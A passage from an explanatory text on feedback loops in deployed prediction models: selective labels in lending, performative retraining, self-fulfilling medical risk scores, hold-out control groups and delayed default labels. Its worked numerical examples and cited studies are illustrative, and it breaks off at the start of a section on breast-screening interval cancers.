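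A doubly robust estimator is a partial safeguard that combines the weights with a second model that predicts the missing outcomes. It gives the right answer on average if either the weights or the second model is correct. *Sequential Decision Problems with Missing Feedback* (Palomba, 2025) combines this estimator with exploration in an algorithm for settings where recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing. The algorithm's regret, its total loss compared with always making the best choice, grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. With a hundred times as many decisions, the average loss per decision would therefore fall to about a tenth. Like all weighting methods, the estimator cannot help if the recorded facts leave out the real reason for refusal.

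### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Lenders and courts may already have useful variation in their records, because some officers and judges approve more cases than others. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 100 loan applications to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 60 loans, of which 6 default, and the lenient officer approves 80, of which 12 default.

The lender can use these figures to estimate the default rate among marginal applicants. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, her 20 additional loans produced 6 additional defaults, a rate of 30%. The lender can also test its model by removing the 20 loans it scores as riskiest from the lenient officer's 80. If those 20 include 9 of her 12 defaults, the remaining 60 loans contain only 3, compared with 6 for the strict officer at the same approval rate. Every outcome in this test is known,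 because the test only removes loans that were already made.

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed this kind of test in 2017. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues used bail decisions by different judges to examine whether a model could do better than the judges. Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues report in *The Terminator of Social Welfare?* that the 2018 simulations suggested decision support could reduce jailing rates by more than 40% with no increase in crime.

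The method requires no new risky loans, but officers must receive comparable applications. If the lender sends its hardest applications to its most experienced officer, a difference in default rates may reflect the applications rather than the officers. The method also provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses.

### Filling in the missing labels

Imputation means filling each missing label with an estimate. The simplest version assumes that every refused applicant would have defaulted, which builds the lender's existing policy into the model. This assumption resembles the manager's habit of remembering all rejected applicants as unsuitable.

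Using the model's own predictions is less crude but can be just as circular. Suppose the model extrapolates from the 600 approved loans and predicts a 15% default rate among the 400 refused applicants. The lender fills in 60 defaults and retrains on all 1,000 cases. The new model will again predict about 15% in both world A and world B, and the larger dataset will make that figure look better supported than it is. The expectation-maximisation algorithm repeatedly estimates the missing labels and refits the model until the results settle. It works if the assumed relationship between facts and outcomes also holds for refused applicants, which the approved cases alone cannot confirm.

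A more cautious approach is to keep a range for each missing label. With no other information, the 400 refused applicants could include from 0 to 400 defaults, so the default rate among all 1,000 applicants lies between 6% and 46%. Such a range is often too wide to guide a decision, but it accurately reflects what the lender knows.

### When applicants also change

These remedies are harder to apply when the model affects the applicants themselves, for instance when a loan improves a borrower's later credit score. Performative prediction is the formal study of predictions that change the data they are later judged on. It examines whether repeated retraining settles at a stable point, where the model already fits the data that its own use produces. Much of this research assumes that every label is observed.

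Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, drop that assumption and show that retraining only on accepted cases can end as far from the stable point as the model's permitted range allows. In their proof's example, every applicant would repay. Ninety per cent of applicants belong to one group and 10% to the other, and the model has a single weight, which can raise the small group's score only by lowering the large group's by the same amount. If the lender could see every label, the best weight would be zero. But any positive weight leads the lender to accept only the small group. Everyone in that group repays, so retraining drives the weight to its maximum, and the lender keeps refusing 90% of applicants, all of whom would repay. A model with one weight is an extreme case, but the failure occurs even though no applicant changes in response to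 the model.

Their remedy uses the true label for each accepted applicant and a pessimistic loss for each refused one. The lender first sets a lowest and a highest plausible probability of default, *l* and *u*. It then trains the model to minimise

$$\bar{\ell} = \ell_0 + \log\left(e^{l\Delta} + e^{u\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \ell_1 - \ell_0$$

where ℓ₁ is the model's loss if the applicant defaults and ℓ₀ its loss if the applicant repays. The result is always at least as large as the true expected loss, provided that the true probability lies between *l* and *u*. For a single refused applicant with a range of 12% to 40%, minimising this formula with the log loss gives a prediction of about 28%. The lender would still refuse him under its limit of 25%, which would be wrong in world A. The method keeps the model from becoming badly overconfident, but it does not discover the missing outcome.

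Valdrighi and colleagues prove that repeated retraining with this loss eventually stays within a distance of

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\eta}$$

from the stable point that full labels would produce. Here κ is the largest error that the missing labels can introduce in one round, and η, which must be below 1, is the fraction of any remaining distance that could survive a round of retraining with full labels. If κ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, the model ends up within 0.2. Narrower ranges for the refused applicants make κ smaller.

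The lender can narrow those ranges if similar applicants have similar risks. Suppose approved applicants of one kind repay 80% of the time, and the repayment probability can change by at most 15 points for each unit of difference between applicants. An applicant one unit away then has a repayment probability between 65% and 95%. As successive models accept different people, more refused applicants closely resemble someone whose outcome was recorded.

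The researchers tested the method in a simulated lending market based on FICO credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The method came closer to the stable point than any of the alternatives, including expectation-maximisation. Adding data from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining made almost no difference. The doubly robust estimator diverged, probably because the lender accepted everyone above a fixed score and no one below it. This left the weighting without the overlap it needs between accepted and refused applicants.

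In these main tests, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed the lender knew the limit on how quickly risk can change between similar applicants. Setting that limit 50% too high increased the final distance from 0.21 to 0.28 but left the average loss unchanged. A real lender with a fixed cut-off cannot work out the limit from its approved loans alone. When the researchers estimated it, they used a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method may need some exploration. A stable point can also be far from the best possible policy.

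### Who decides which labels the model receives

When a person makes the final decision, her overrides also determine which outcomes the model is trained on. Researchers can measure this effect only if they know what would have happened had she decided differently. *The Terminator of Social Welfare?* used an economic game to obtain these outcomes. Two players each start with 10 units. The first decides whether to send her units to the second, who then decides whether to send her own 10 in return. Every transfer doubles in value. If both players send their units, each ends with 20, but if only the first player does, she ends with nothing.

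Like a lender, the first player has to predict whether trusting the other person will pay off. The second players had stated in advance what they would do in either case, so the researchers knew how each would have responded even when the first player sent nothing. They built an AI system to decide for the first player and biased some versions against women by training them on unrepresentative data. The unbiased version did better than people. As the bias increased, the system's advantage shrank until it did worse than people, and men were worse off too.

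This damage did not show in the outcomes an organisation would normally see, where all the systems appeared to perform equally well. A common measure is precision, the share of accepted cases that turn out well. A system that refuses many trustworthy women can still have high precision, because the women it refuses are not counted. Retraining on new cases gradually reduced the bias, but this was in a stable setting where nobody else was discriminating.

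Bauer, Heigl and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops in Machine Learning*, examined what happens when that last condition fails. In their simulations of sequential decisions such as loan approvals, based on existing empirical data, continuously updating the model reduced discrimination and improved economic results over time. Human decision-makers who could override the model sometimes prevented this correction, and could make an initially unbiased model discriminatory.

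Overrides can slow the correction. Suppose 80% of women applicants would repay, but the model's first 100 records of women come from an unrepresentative group in which only 60 repaid. The model recommends loans for 50 more women. If the officer approves all of them and 40 repay, the recorded repayment rate rises to 67%. If she refuses 40 of the 50 and 8 of the remaining 10 repay, it rises only to 62%. Each refusal removes a label that might have corrected the model, and the lender cannot show that any particular refusal was a mistake.

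Overrides in the other direction can help. When the officer approved the bakery against the model's score, she added a label. Such labels are not a random sample, because she had heard something favourable about these applicants, but they record outcomes for applicants the model would have rejected.

The simulations do not show how often real loan officers block a model's correction, and they should not be read as a case against human review. The Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, which supported the work, recommends in *Algorithmic Discrimination* that organisations which keep retraining their models add safeguards to stop staff from continuing discriminatory patterns. A lender could count how often officers refuse loans that the model recommends for each group of applicants, then approve a random share of those applications. These borrowers' repayment records would show whether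 the officers had noticed a risk that the model missed or were turning away good borrowers.

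## Outcomes changed by the decision itself

A lender has no repayment outcome for a loan it refused. In confounding by intervention, the lender has an outcome, but its own response to the model's score has changed it. If halving the loan had saved the bakery from default, the repayment would have entered the training data as evidence that borrowers with two late payments are safe. Davis, Walsh and Matheny warn in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) that retraining on such outcomes can remove the signals that made a model useful.

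The distortion can go in either direction, depending on how people act on the score. A prediction is self-defeating if their actions prevent the predicted outcome and self-fulfilling if they cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a self-fulfilling example from banking, in which a lender charges a borrower more interest because of a high risk score and the higher payments cause the default. The bakery's 30% score could be self-defeating if the lender cut the amount, or self-fulfilling if it raised the rate.

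### Alarms that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital treats patients when its model predicts at least a 30% risk of a dangerous drop in blood pressure. The model gives 100 patients a risk of 40%, which is correct if they go untreated. Treatment halves the risk to 20%. Staff treat 90 of the patients and miss ten, so 18 treated patients and 4 untreated patients have a dangerous drop, 22 in all. The hospital then retrains the model on these patients, and it learns to predict a risk of 22%. The next 100 similar patients score below the threshold, so nobody treats them and 40 have a dangerous drop.

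| Round | Score | Patients treated | Events | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90 | 22 | 22% |
| 2 | 22% | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 90 | 22 | 22% |

Each retrained model fits the previous round perfectly but mispredicts the next. Pooling the data does not solve the problem. The first two rounds together give a risk of 31%, just enough to trigger treatment, but adding the third round, with its 22 events, lowers the average to 28% and treatment stops again.

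Staff also learn from these outcomes, and they can overestimate the share of false alarms if they ignore treatment. After the first round, they have seen 100 alarms and 22 events, so 78% of the alarms seem to have been false. But 72 of the 78 patients without an event had been treated, and for any one of them nobody can tell whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked. A decision log that records the action taken allows a better estimate. Six of the ten untreated patients had no event, which suggests that about 60% of alarms are false. Treatment prevented 18 events, which staff could not observe. Feedback to staff should therefore report treated and untreated patients separately.

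*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a model that warns of low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, and the model appears to overestimate risk. Models whose warnings lead to the most successful treatment may therefore look the least accurate, and clinicians may stop using them. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians act on the warnings. If they nearly always do, an apparent drop in accuracy may mean that the treatment is working.

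The two explanations can be hard to tell apart. Davis and colleagues followed LACE+, a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. In the last year, readmissions may have begun to fall below the number the model predicted. This could mean that care had improved or that the model had drifted out of calibration, and the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions can't distinguish between them.

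### Refusals that come true

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the opposite loop with a hypothetical case involving ECMO, life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. From 2020 to 2025 it refuses such patients and they die, so the model predicts a 0% chance for them after it is retrained on those years.

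The first prediction was only one point below the threshold and could have been an ordinary estimation error. After one round of refusals, nothing in the data contradicts it. The clinicians' experience supports it too, since every transplant patient they turned away has died. If better equipment could by then save a quarter of these patients, neither the data nor the clinicians' experience would show it, because no such patient receives ECMO. This is also a case of selective labels, but it is more misleading than a refused loan because the hospital has a recorded death that seems to confirm the prediction, while a lender knows it has no outcome for an applicant it refused.

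Einhorn and Hogarth's waiter makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. He believes he can spot generous customers, and he gives better service to the ones he picks out. Suppose every customer tips 20% after good service and 10% after poor service.

| | Good service | Poor service |
|---|---|---|
| Customers he expects to tip well | 20% (his usual practice) | 10% (seen only in an experiment) |
| Customers he expects to tip badly | 20% (seen only in an experiment) | 10% (his usual practice) |

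When the waiter gives good service only to the customers he expects to tip well, they tip 20% and everyone else tips 10%. His record looks perfect, although he has no ability to judge customers. In Einhorn and Hogarth's experiment, he would also give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well, and good service to some he expects to tip badly. Customers who get the same service then turn out to tip the same amount, whatever he predicted, which shows that his predictions are worthless and that good service caused the higher tips.

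### When a rising AUC means harm

Monitoring a model's accuracy after deployment can be a very poor way to detect harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical case, a hospital has always given palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the new rule withholds it from the patients it helps.

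With 100 patients in each group, the figures might look like this.

| | Predicted survival | Survivors with radiotherapy for all | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 (still treated) |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 (no longer treated) |
| AUC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months. The model nevertheless ranks patients better than before, because the group with the lower scores now does even worse.

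Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Patients in their setting differ in one yes-or-no feature *x*, and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. Under the new rule π, it treats a patient (1) only if the score *f(x)* is above a threshold λ, and otherwise does not (0):

$$\pi_f(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)>\lambda\\ 0 & \text{if } f(x)\le\lambda\end{cases}$$

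They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises under the new rule, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. If treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, every model in this setting is self-fulfilling, because the new rule changes the treatment of only one group. If everyone was treated before, the low-scoring group loses treatment and its rate of the outcome falls. If no one was treated before, the high-scoring group gains treatment and its rate rises. In both cases the gap between the groups widens, and the AUC depends on that gap.

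A second result is that the new rule harms a group if it withdraws a treatment that was helping or adds one that hurts. Together, the two results show that if a model predicts survival, the treatment helps both groups, and the hospital used to treat everyone, the new rule always harms patients and the AUC never falls. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on historical data, so an AUC of 0.95 before deployment offers no more protection than one of 0.55. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found such harmful models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1.

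A hospital can also work out from the change in AUC whether patients benefited or were harmed, if it knows what its model predicts and which patients it treated before using the model.

| The score predicts | New rule | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat high scores | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat high scores | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
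| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat high scores | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat high scores | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the first row, and the blood-pressure alarms belong in the last if staff treat every flagged patient. Suppose the ward also has 100 unflagged patients, each with a 10% risk. Before anyone acts on the alarms, the model's AUC is 0.70. Treating all the flagged patients cuts their events from 40 to 20, and the AUC falls to 0.60. If the hospital withdrew the model because of that drop, flagged patients would again have 40 events instead of 20.

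The table rests on strong assumptions. The earlier practice must have been the same for every patient, so the table does not apply to a hospital where doctors used their judgement about whom to treat, as they usually do. The mix of patients must stay the same, the score must divide them into just two groups, and staff must follow the rule. AUC can also change for other reasons, such as a model transferring poorly to new patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to check for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper trial, and do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

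### Calibration that survives deployment

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would have revealed a problem that the AUC did not. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. However, a beneficial model also loses calibration, as the blood-pressure alarms did when the event rate fell to 22% from a predicted 40%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take a model that is calibrated on historical data, and a new rule that treats some patients and not others. The model is still calibrated after deployment if and only if, for every group *x*,

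$$\pi_0(x)=\pi_f(x)\quad\text{or}\quad P(Y_1=1\mid x)=P(Y_0=1\mid x)$$

Here π₀ is the earlier practice, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the outcomes with and without treatment. In words, either the group's treatment did not change, or it changed and made no difference. So in this setting, a model that stays calibrated has had no effect on outcomes. With many features, this conclusion is less certain because benefits for some patients could cancel out harm to others with the same score.

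This complicates the advice to monitor calibration. Lasting calibration is a good sign in a weather forecast or a loan officer's private estimate, but in a model meant to change treatment, it suggests that the model has changed nothing. If the model loses calibration, something has changed, and the hospital has to look at patients' outcomes to find out whether the change was for the better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring AI focuses mostly on predictive performance.

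### Stable models and the best model

These examples follow a single deployment. To study what happens over many rounds, researchers use performative prediction, a framework introduced by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) in *Performative Prediction*. Write θ for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises while people use that model. The loss of another model θ′ on those data is

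$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta')\right]$$

where *z* is a case with its outcome and ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared error. Ordinary retraining keeps θ fixed, because the data already exist, and searches for the θ′ with the smallest loss. A model is stable if this search leads back to the model itself. The best model is the one with the smallest loss on the data that its own use creates, a quantity known as the performative risk:

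$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{\text{stable}},\theta'),\qquad \theta_{\text{best}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$$

Suppose a model predicts a single risk, θ, for one group of patients, and staff give more care as θ rises, so that the event rate is 0.40 − 0.5θ. With no model in use, the rate is 40%, so the first model predicts 40%. Staff respond with enough care to bring the rate down to 20%. Repeated retraining then gives predictions of 20%, 30%, 25%, and eventually about 27%, the stable point, where the prediction matches the event rate.

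The best model in this example predicts 32.5%. This is too high, but its expected squared error is 0.189, compared with 0.196 at the stable point. The higher score prompts more care, which lowers the event rate to about 24%, and rarer events are easier to predict. Retraining would never settle on this model, because a prediction of 24% fits the resulting data better. The two models are close here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from the best one. It develops methods that minimise the performative risk directly, for settings where the loss and the population's response meet certain conditions.

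*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that data from a stable model's own use cannot refute its optimality, but the ECMO case shows that such a model can still lead to terrible outcomes. The retrained model predicts 0% survival, the hospital refuses the patients, and all of them die. The model is stable, and it has the lowest possible performative risk because its predictions contain no error. Performative risk measures how well a model predicts the outcomes it helps to cause, but a hospital also has to consider whether those outcomes are good.

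### How repeated retraining can swing

Whether retraining settles down depends on how strongly people react to the score. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied what they call naive updating, in which an organisation fits each new score to the latest outcomes and puts it in place of the old one. A patient's new score is then a function *h* of the previous score:

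$$\rho_{e+1}=h(\rho_e)$$

The function slopes downwards because a higher score brings more intervention, which lowers the risk. Exactly one score therefore equals the risk it leads to. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, scores that start anywhere else never settle and end up alternating between two values. The scores converge if people respond mildly enough to changes in the score and the risk responds mildly enough to what they do. In the example above, the slope was −0.5, so the swings died out.

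In one of Liley and colleagues' illustrations, staff have limited resources, so they reduce a treatable risk factor in patients who score above 50% and let it rise in patients who score below. The table applies the paper's formulas to two patients who both start with a true risk of 88%. The second patient's treatable factor is twice as large, but the factors nobody can change are more favourable.

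| | First score | Second | Third | Fourth | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller treatable factor | 88% | 60% | 83% | 64% | Settles at 73% |
| Larger treatable factor | 88% | 25% | 98% | 13% | Alternates between 12% and 99% |

The second patient, whom staff can help most, gets intensive care in one period and almost none in the next. Liley and colleagues assumed a perfect fitting method, so every score in the table accurately estimates the risk when staff act on the previous score, and more data or a better algorithm would not stop the swings. The scheme is idealised in that it uses only the latest period's data and each period brings new patients with the same characteristics. Where staff react less predictably, the swings might be harder to recognise.

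Liley and colleagues construct a case in which the fitting method improves from one period to the next but the measured performance of the deployed score declines, because interventions have altered the outcomes. An organisation that saw those results could reject an improved model. They also show that when scores do converge, they do not necessarily prevent the most bad outcomes for a given budget. Naive updating is safe if nobody acts on the score, for example if surgeons use a heart-surgery risk score only to tell patients their odds and not to decide whether to operate.

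### Replacing a score that doctors already use

Scotland's health service has faced this problem with SPARRA, a model that estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Version 3 dates from 2012, and the health service uses it to calculate scores every month for almost the entire population. General practitioners can look up their patients' scores and offer extra care to those at high risk.

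In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 of the tool from the records of about 4.8 million residents, raising the AUC from 0.781 to 0.799. When each version picked out the 50,000 people most at risk, version 4's group included about 4,000 more people than the earlier version's who went on to be admitted or die, which the researchers counted as the same outcome.

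Version 4 was trained on data from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see version 3's scores. Suppose version 3 estimates a patient's risk of admission at 40%, her doctor arranges regular check-ups, and patients like her end up with an admission rate of 22%. Version 4 learns to predict 22% for such patients. That is the right figure when the doctor has seen the 40% score, but if version 4 replaces version 3, doctors will no longer see that score, and the check-ups may stop. Version 3 was less exposed to this problem because earlier versions of the score had covered less than 30% of the population.

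In principle, doctors could act on the version 3 score first and then on the version 4 score, which would recreate the conditions under which version 4 was accurate. Liley, Bohner and colleagues considered that impractical and proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. The patient in the example would keep her score of 40%. This method slightly reduces discrimination and calibration, and it can correct only underestimates. If version 3 overestimated someone's risk from the start, the combined score does too, and the patient takes up care that others may need more.

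Nobody knows how large the distortion is. Doctors throughout Scotland have access to version 3, so there is no comparable group of patients whose doctors never had it. Some doctors may have ignored the scores, in which case version 4 would be nearly unbiased. The researchers guarded against a bias they could not measure, which seems reasonable when a mistake would deprive high-risk people of care.

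### Three ways to recover the missing comparison

To avoid these errors, an organisation needs to know what would have happened without the intervention. It can estimate this with a model, observe it in a control group, or reconstruct it from a trial.

| Remedy | What it provides | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the outcome under a stated treatment | A separate risk with and without treatment | Records of treatment, and a trial or full data on why people chose it | Unrecorded reasons for treating some patients and not others |
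| Keep a randomised control group | Outcomes that the score did not influence | Permission to withhold the score from some people | Small groups, ethical objections, staff who remember the scores |
| Weight trial data | A more precise test of the model's accuracy | A trial that randomised the intervention | Poor estimates of risk or treatment effect |

#### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

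An ordinary model trained on the flagged patients gives a single figure of 22%, which mixes treated and untreated patients. A model that includes the treatment can give separate figures, 40% without it and 20% with it. Both figures stay the same in the next round of data, whatever share of patients the staff treat. They are also more useful for deciding whom to treat. In the radiotherapy example, a model of this kind would show that treatment raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and leaves it at 60% for slow-growing ones.

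The accuracy of the estimated untreated risk depends on why some patients went untreated. If staff missed the ten at random, the four events among them give a fair, though very rough, estimate. If staff skipped the ten who looked healthiest and only one had an event, a naive comparison would put the untreated risk at 10% and the treated risk at about 20%, so treatment would seem to double the risk. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend training such models on randomised trials where possible. A model trained on ordinary records has to adjust for everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and the reasons in the decision log can help with this.

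A related approach is to predict what would happen if nobody used the model. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift*, show that, under certain conditions, this prediction stays the same when the model is retrained. The prediction does not minimise the performative risk. For the blood-pressure alarms, it would stay at 40% while 22% of patients had events, so a routine calibration check would mark it as wrong. The hospital would have to tell its staff and auditors clearly that the score describes the risk without the alarm.

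#### Keeping a randomised control group

Liley and colleagues' most practical suggestion is a hold-out set, a group of people picked at random in each period for whom the organisation calculates no score. Because nobody can act on a score for these people, their outcomes reflect the risk without its influence. The organisation can train the next model on this group, and can compare the group's outcomes with everyone else's to see whether the score helps.

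Patients in the held-out group lose the benefit of the score. If the hospital holds out 100 patients who would have been flagged, and staff treat none of them, 40 will have an event instead of 22. The hospital can then estimate the 40% event rate without treatment to within about ten percentage points. If it held out ten patients, only two more would be expected to have an event, but the margin of error would be about 30 points. The choice is easier for a lender that normally halves loans to applicants with high scores. It can lend the full amount to a random tenth of them, and the cost falls largely on the lender itself.

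Outcomes in a hold-out set also differ slightly from the untreated risk, because doctors treat patients who worry them even without a score. Doctors who have used the model for years may also have learned which patients it flags, and may treat similar patients in the control group. People in Green and Chen's lending experiment apparently learned from earlier scores in this way. Randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals reduces the problem, because staff in the control group never use the model. Both van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's groups consider such cluster-randomised trials the best test of whether a model helps patients. But a trial can take several years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

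#### Weighting trial data to test the model

When an organisation has already run a randomised trial of an intervention, the usual way to test a model's predictions of untreated risk is to use only the control group. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes a method that also uses the treated patients. Averaging the AUC from both groups would give a biased result, because the intervention changed the outcomes in one of them. The method instead uses two ways to reconstruct the outcomes the treated patients would have had without the intervention, and averages the results.

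The first way ignores what happened to the treated patients and relies on their estimated untreated risk. A patient with a risk of 40% counts as 0.4 of a patient with the event and 0.6 of a patient without it. The second starts from the observed events and adds back those that the treatment prevented. If 20 of 100 treated patients had an event and the treatment lowers each patient's risk by 20 points, the method adds 0.2 of an event per patient, which brings the total to 40. Chen and colleagues then combine the two groups as

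$$\mathrm{AUC}=(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{control}}+\pi\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reconstructed}}$$

where π is now the share of patients who received the intervention.

The weighted method was tested on a trial at Michigan Medicine that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive a follow-up telephone call or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than the index it was using. The standard method, which used only patients in the control group, needed more than 1,000 patients, 423 of them controls, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The weighted method needed about 200.

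That gain depends on good estimates of each patient's untreated risk and treatment effect. In simulations, it shrank as Chen and colleagues made those estimates noisier. If an estimate of untreated risk shares a candidate model's errors, it could also make that model look better than it is, so the hospital should check the estimates before relying on them. The method also has a narrower scope than a cluster-randomised trial. It can show which model better predicts who would return to hospital without a telephone call, but the patient most likely to return is not always the one a call would help.

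## Outcomes that come late or are mostly chance

Both learners can go wrong by using an outcome too early or drawing too strong a conclusion from it, even when the lender will eventually observe the outcome and has done nothing to alter it. Suppose 12% of one-year loans default, spread evenly over the year. After three months, 3% of a batch will have defaulted. The other 97% of borrowers have not repaid yet, but if the lender's program counts them as having repaid, the model learns that the risk is 3% instead of 12%.

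| Age of a batch of 1,000 loans | Defaults so far | Apparent rate | Share of its defaults already visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 120 | 12% | 100% |
| 9 months | 90 | 9% | 75% |
| 6 months | 60 | 6% | 50% |
| 3 months | 30 | 3% | 25% |

The four batches are equally risky, yet lending seems to get safer every quarter. An officer who reviews her recent loans sees the same pattern and may conclude that her judgement is improving.

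Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, call the last column a batch's maturity. If *n* is the number of loans in each batch, *S* a batch's defaults so far and *m* its maturity, the lender can estimate the final rate from all the batches together as

$$\hat{p}=\frac{\sum_j S_j}{n\sum_j m_j}$$

Here that is 300 / (1,000 × 2.5), or 12%. Simply pooling the loans would give 300 / 4,000, or 7.5%.

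More data can make the uncorrected error worse. Some programs automatically choose how much history to use and drop older cases when they differ from recent ones. With enough loans, such a program reliably detects that the three-month batch differs from the six-month batch, discards everything older and estimates 3%. When Yin and colleagues tried one of these programs on mortgages, its error rose to 90% as the sample grew, while a version that accounted for maturity ended at 50%.

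### Waiting, modelling the delay and reweighting

The simplest correction is to train only on loans whose outcome is final. The labels are then right, but the model is trained on no loans from the past year, or from the past five years if the loans run that long. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public credit-default data, retrains every model it tests only on resolved loans and uses it to score only applications that arrive afterwards. In an illustration with 100 applications, number 50 is scored by a model fitted on 26 labels. An earlier release of the benchmark would have scored it with a model fitted twelve steps after the application arrived, on 43 labels. A lender that tests its own model in the earlier way will overestimate how well the model handles new applicants.

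A second correction estimates how long the event takes to occur. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) dealt with purchases that can follow an advertisement by up to a month. It added a model of the delay, which helps to determine whether someone who has not bought anything is a true negative or whether it is too early to tell. For a loan with no default so far, the chance that it will still default is

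$$\frac{p(1-m)}{1-pm}$$

where *p* is the final default rate. With *p* at 12%, this is 9.3% after three months and 3.3% after nine. The absence of an event is therefore evidence in itself, a point that *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) makes about patients whose test results have not yet crossed a threshold. The lender can enter each unresolved three-month loan as 0.093 of a default. The 970 such loans then add 90 expected defaults to the 30 it has seen.

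Survival analysis estimates, month by month, the chance that a loan still running will default in the next month. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025) explains how lenders can use survival analysis to estimate credit losses. If a loan has been observed for only three months and has not defaulted, the method counts three months without a default and treats its later outcome as unknown.

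These methods assume that new loans go bad at the same pace as old ones. If a batch's defaults arrive twice as early, 6% of its loans have defaulted after three months, and the corrected estimate of the final rate is 24%, although the true final rate is still 12%. It is hard to detect the change in pace from the batch's early data. In one calculation by Yin and colleagues, for loans followed for two years of a seven-year period, a lender that did not know the pace would need 58 times as much data to match the precision of one that did.

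Reweighting keeps the early labels but changes how much each one counts. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) gives the weight as

$$w(x)=\frac{P(C=y\mid x)}{P(Y=y\mid x)}$$

where *C* is the final label, *Y* the label so far and *y* the value recorded for this case. In the three-month batch, each default counts as 0.12 / 0.03 = 4 loans and every other loan as about 0.91. The average comes out right, but 30 defaults now stand for 120, so three more by chance would add twelve. The weights also depend on the same assumption about timing.

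Yin and colleagues compared these approaches on American mortgages. For each year from 2006 to 2018, they trained a model on what a lender would have known at the end of that year and used it to predict the seven-year default rate for the six most recent years of loans.

| Labels used for training | Median error, 2006–12 | Median error, 2013–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved loans counted as good | 66% | 59% |
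| Only loans old enough to be final | 78% | 116% |
| Model of the delay | 38% | 23% |
| Weights based on elapsed time | 56% | 53% |
| True final outcomes, unknown at the time | 3% | 3% |

Waiting did worse than ignoring the problem, because default rates changed tenfold during the housing crisis and the older loans were made under different conditions. A monthly survival model without economic data also failed, with errors of 71% and 144%, because its timing pattern came from crisis-era loans. Those comparisons were exploratory. In Yin and colleagues' preregistered replication, correcting for maturity cut the error by 73% on small-business loans and by 91% on federal civil cases, compared with treating early labels as final. On mortgages, the correction barely changed how the model ranked borrowers within a year, so it matters most to a lender that compares each score with a fixed cutoff.

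### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening has a delay that no organisation can shorten. A radiologist who recalls a woman for more tests soon learns whether she has cancer, but doctors find a missed cancer only when it causes symptoms or the next screening detects it. Sweden invites most women every 1.5 to 2 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening.

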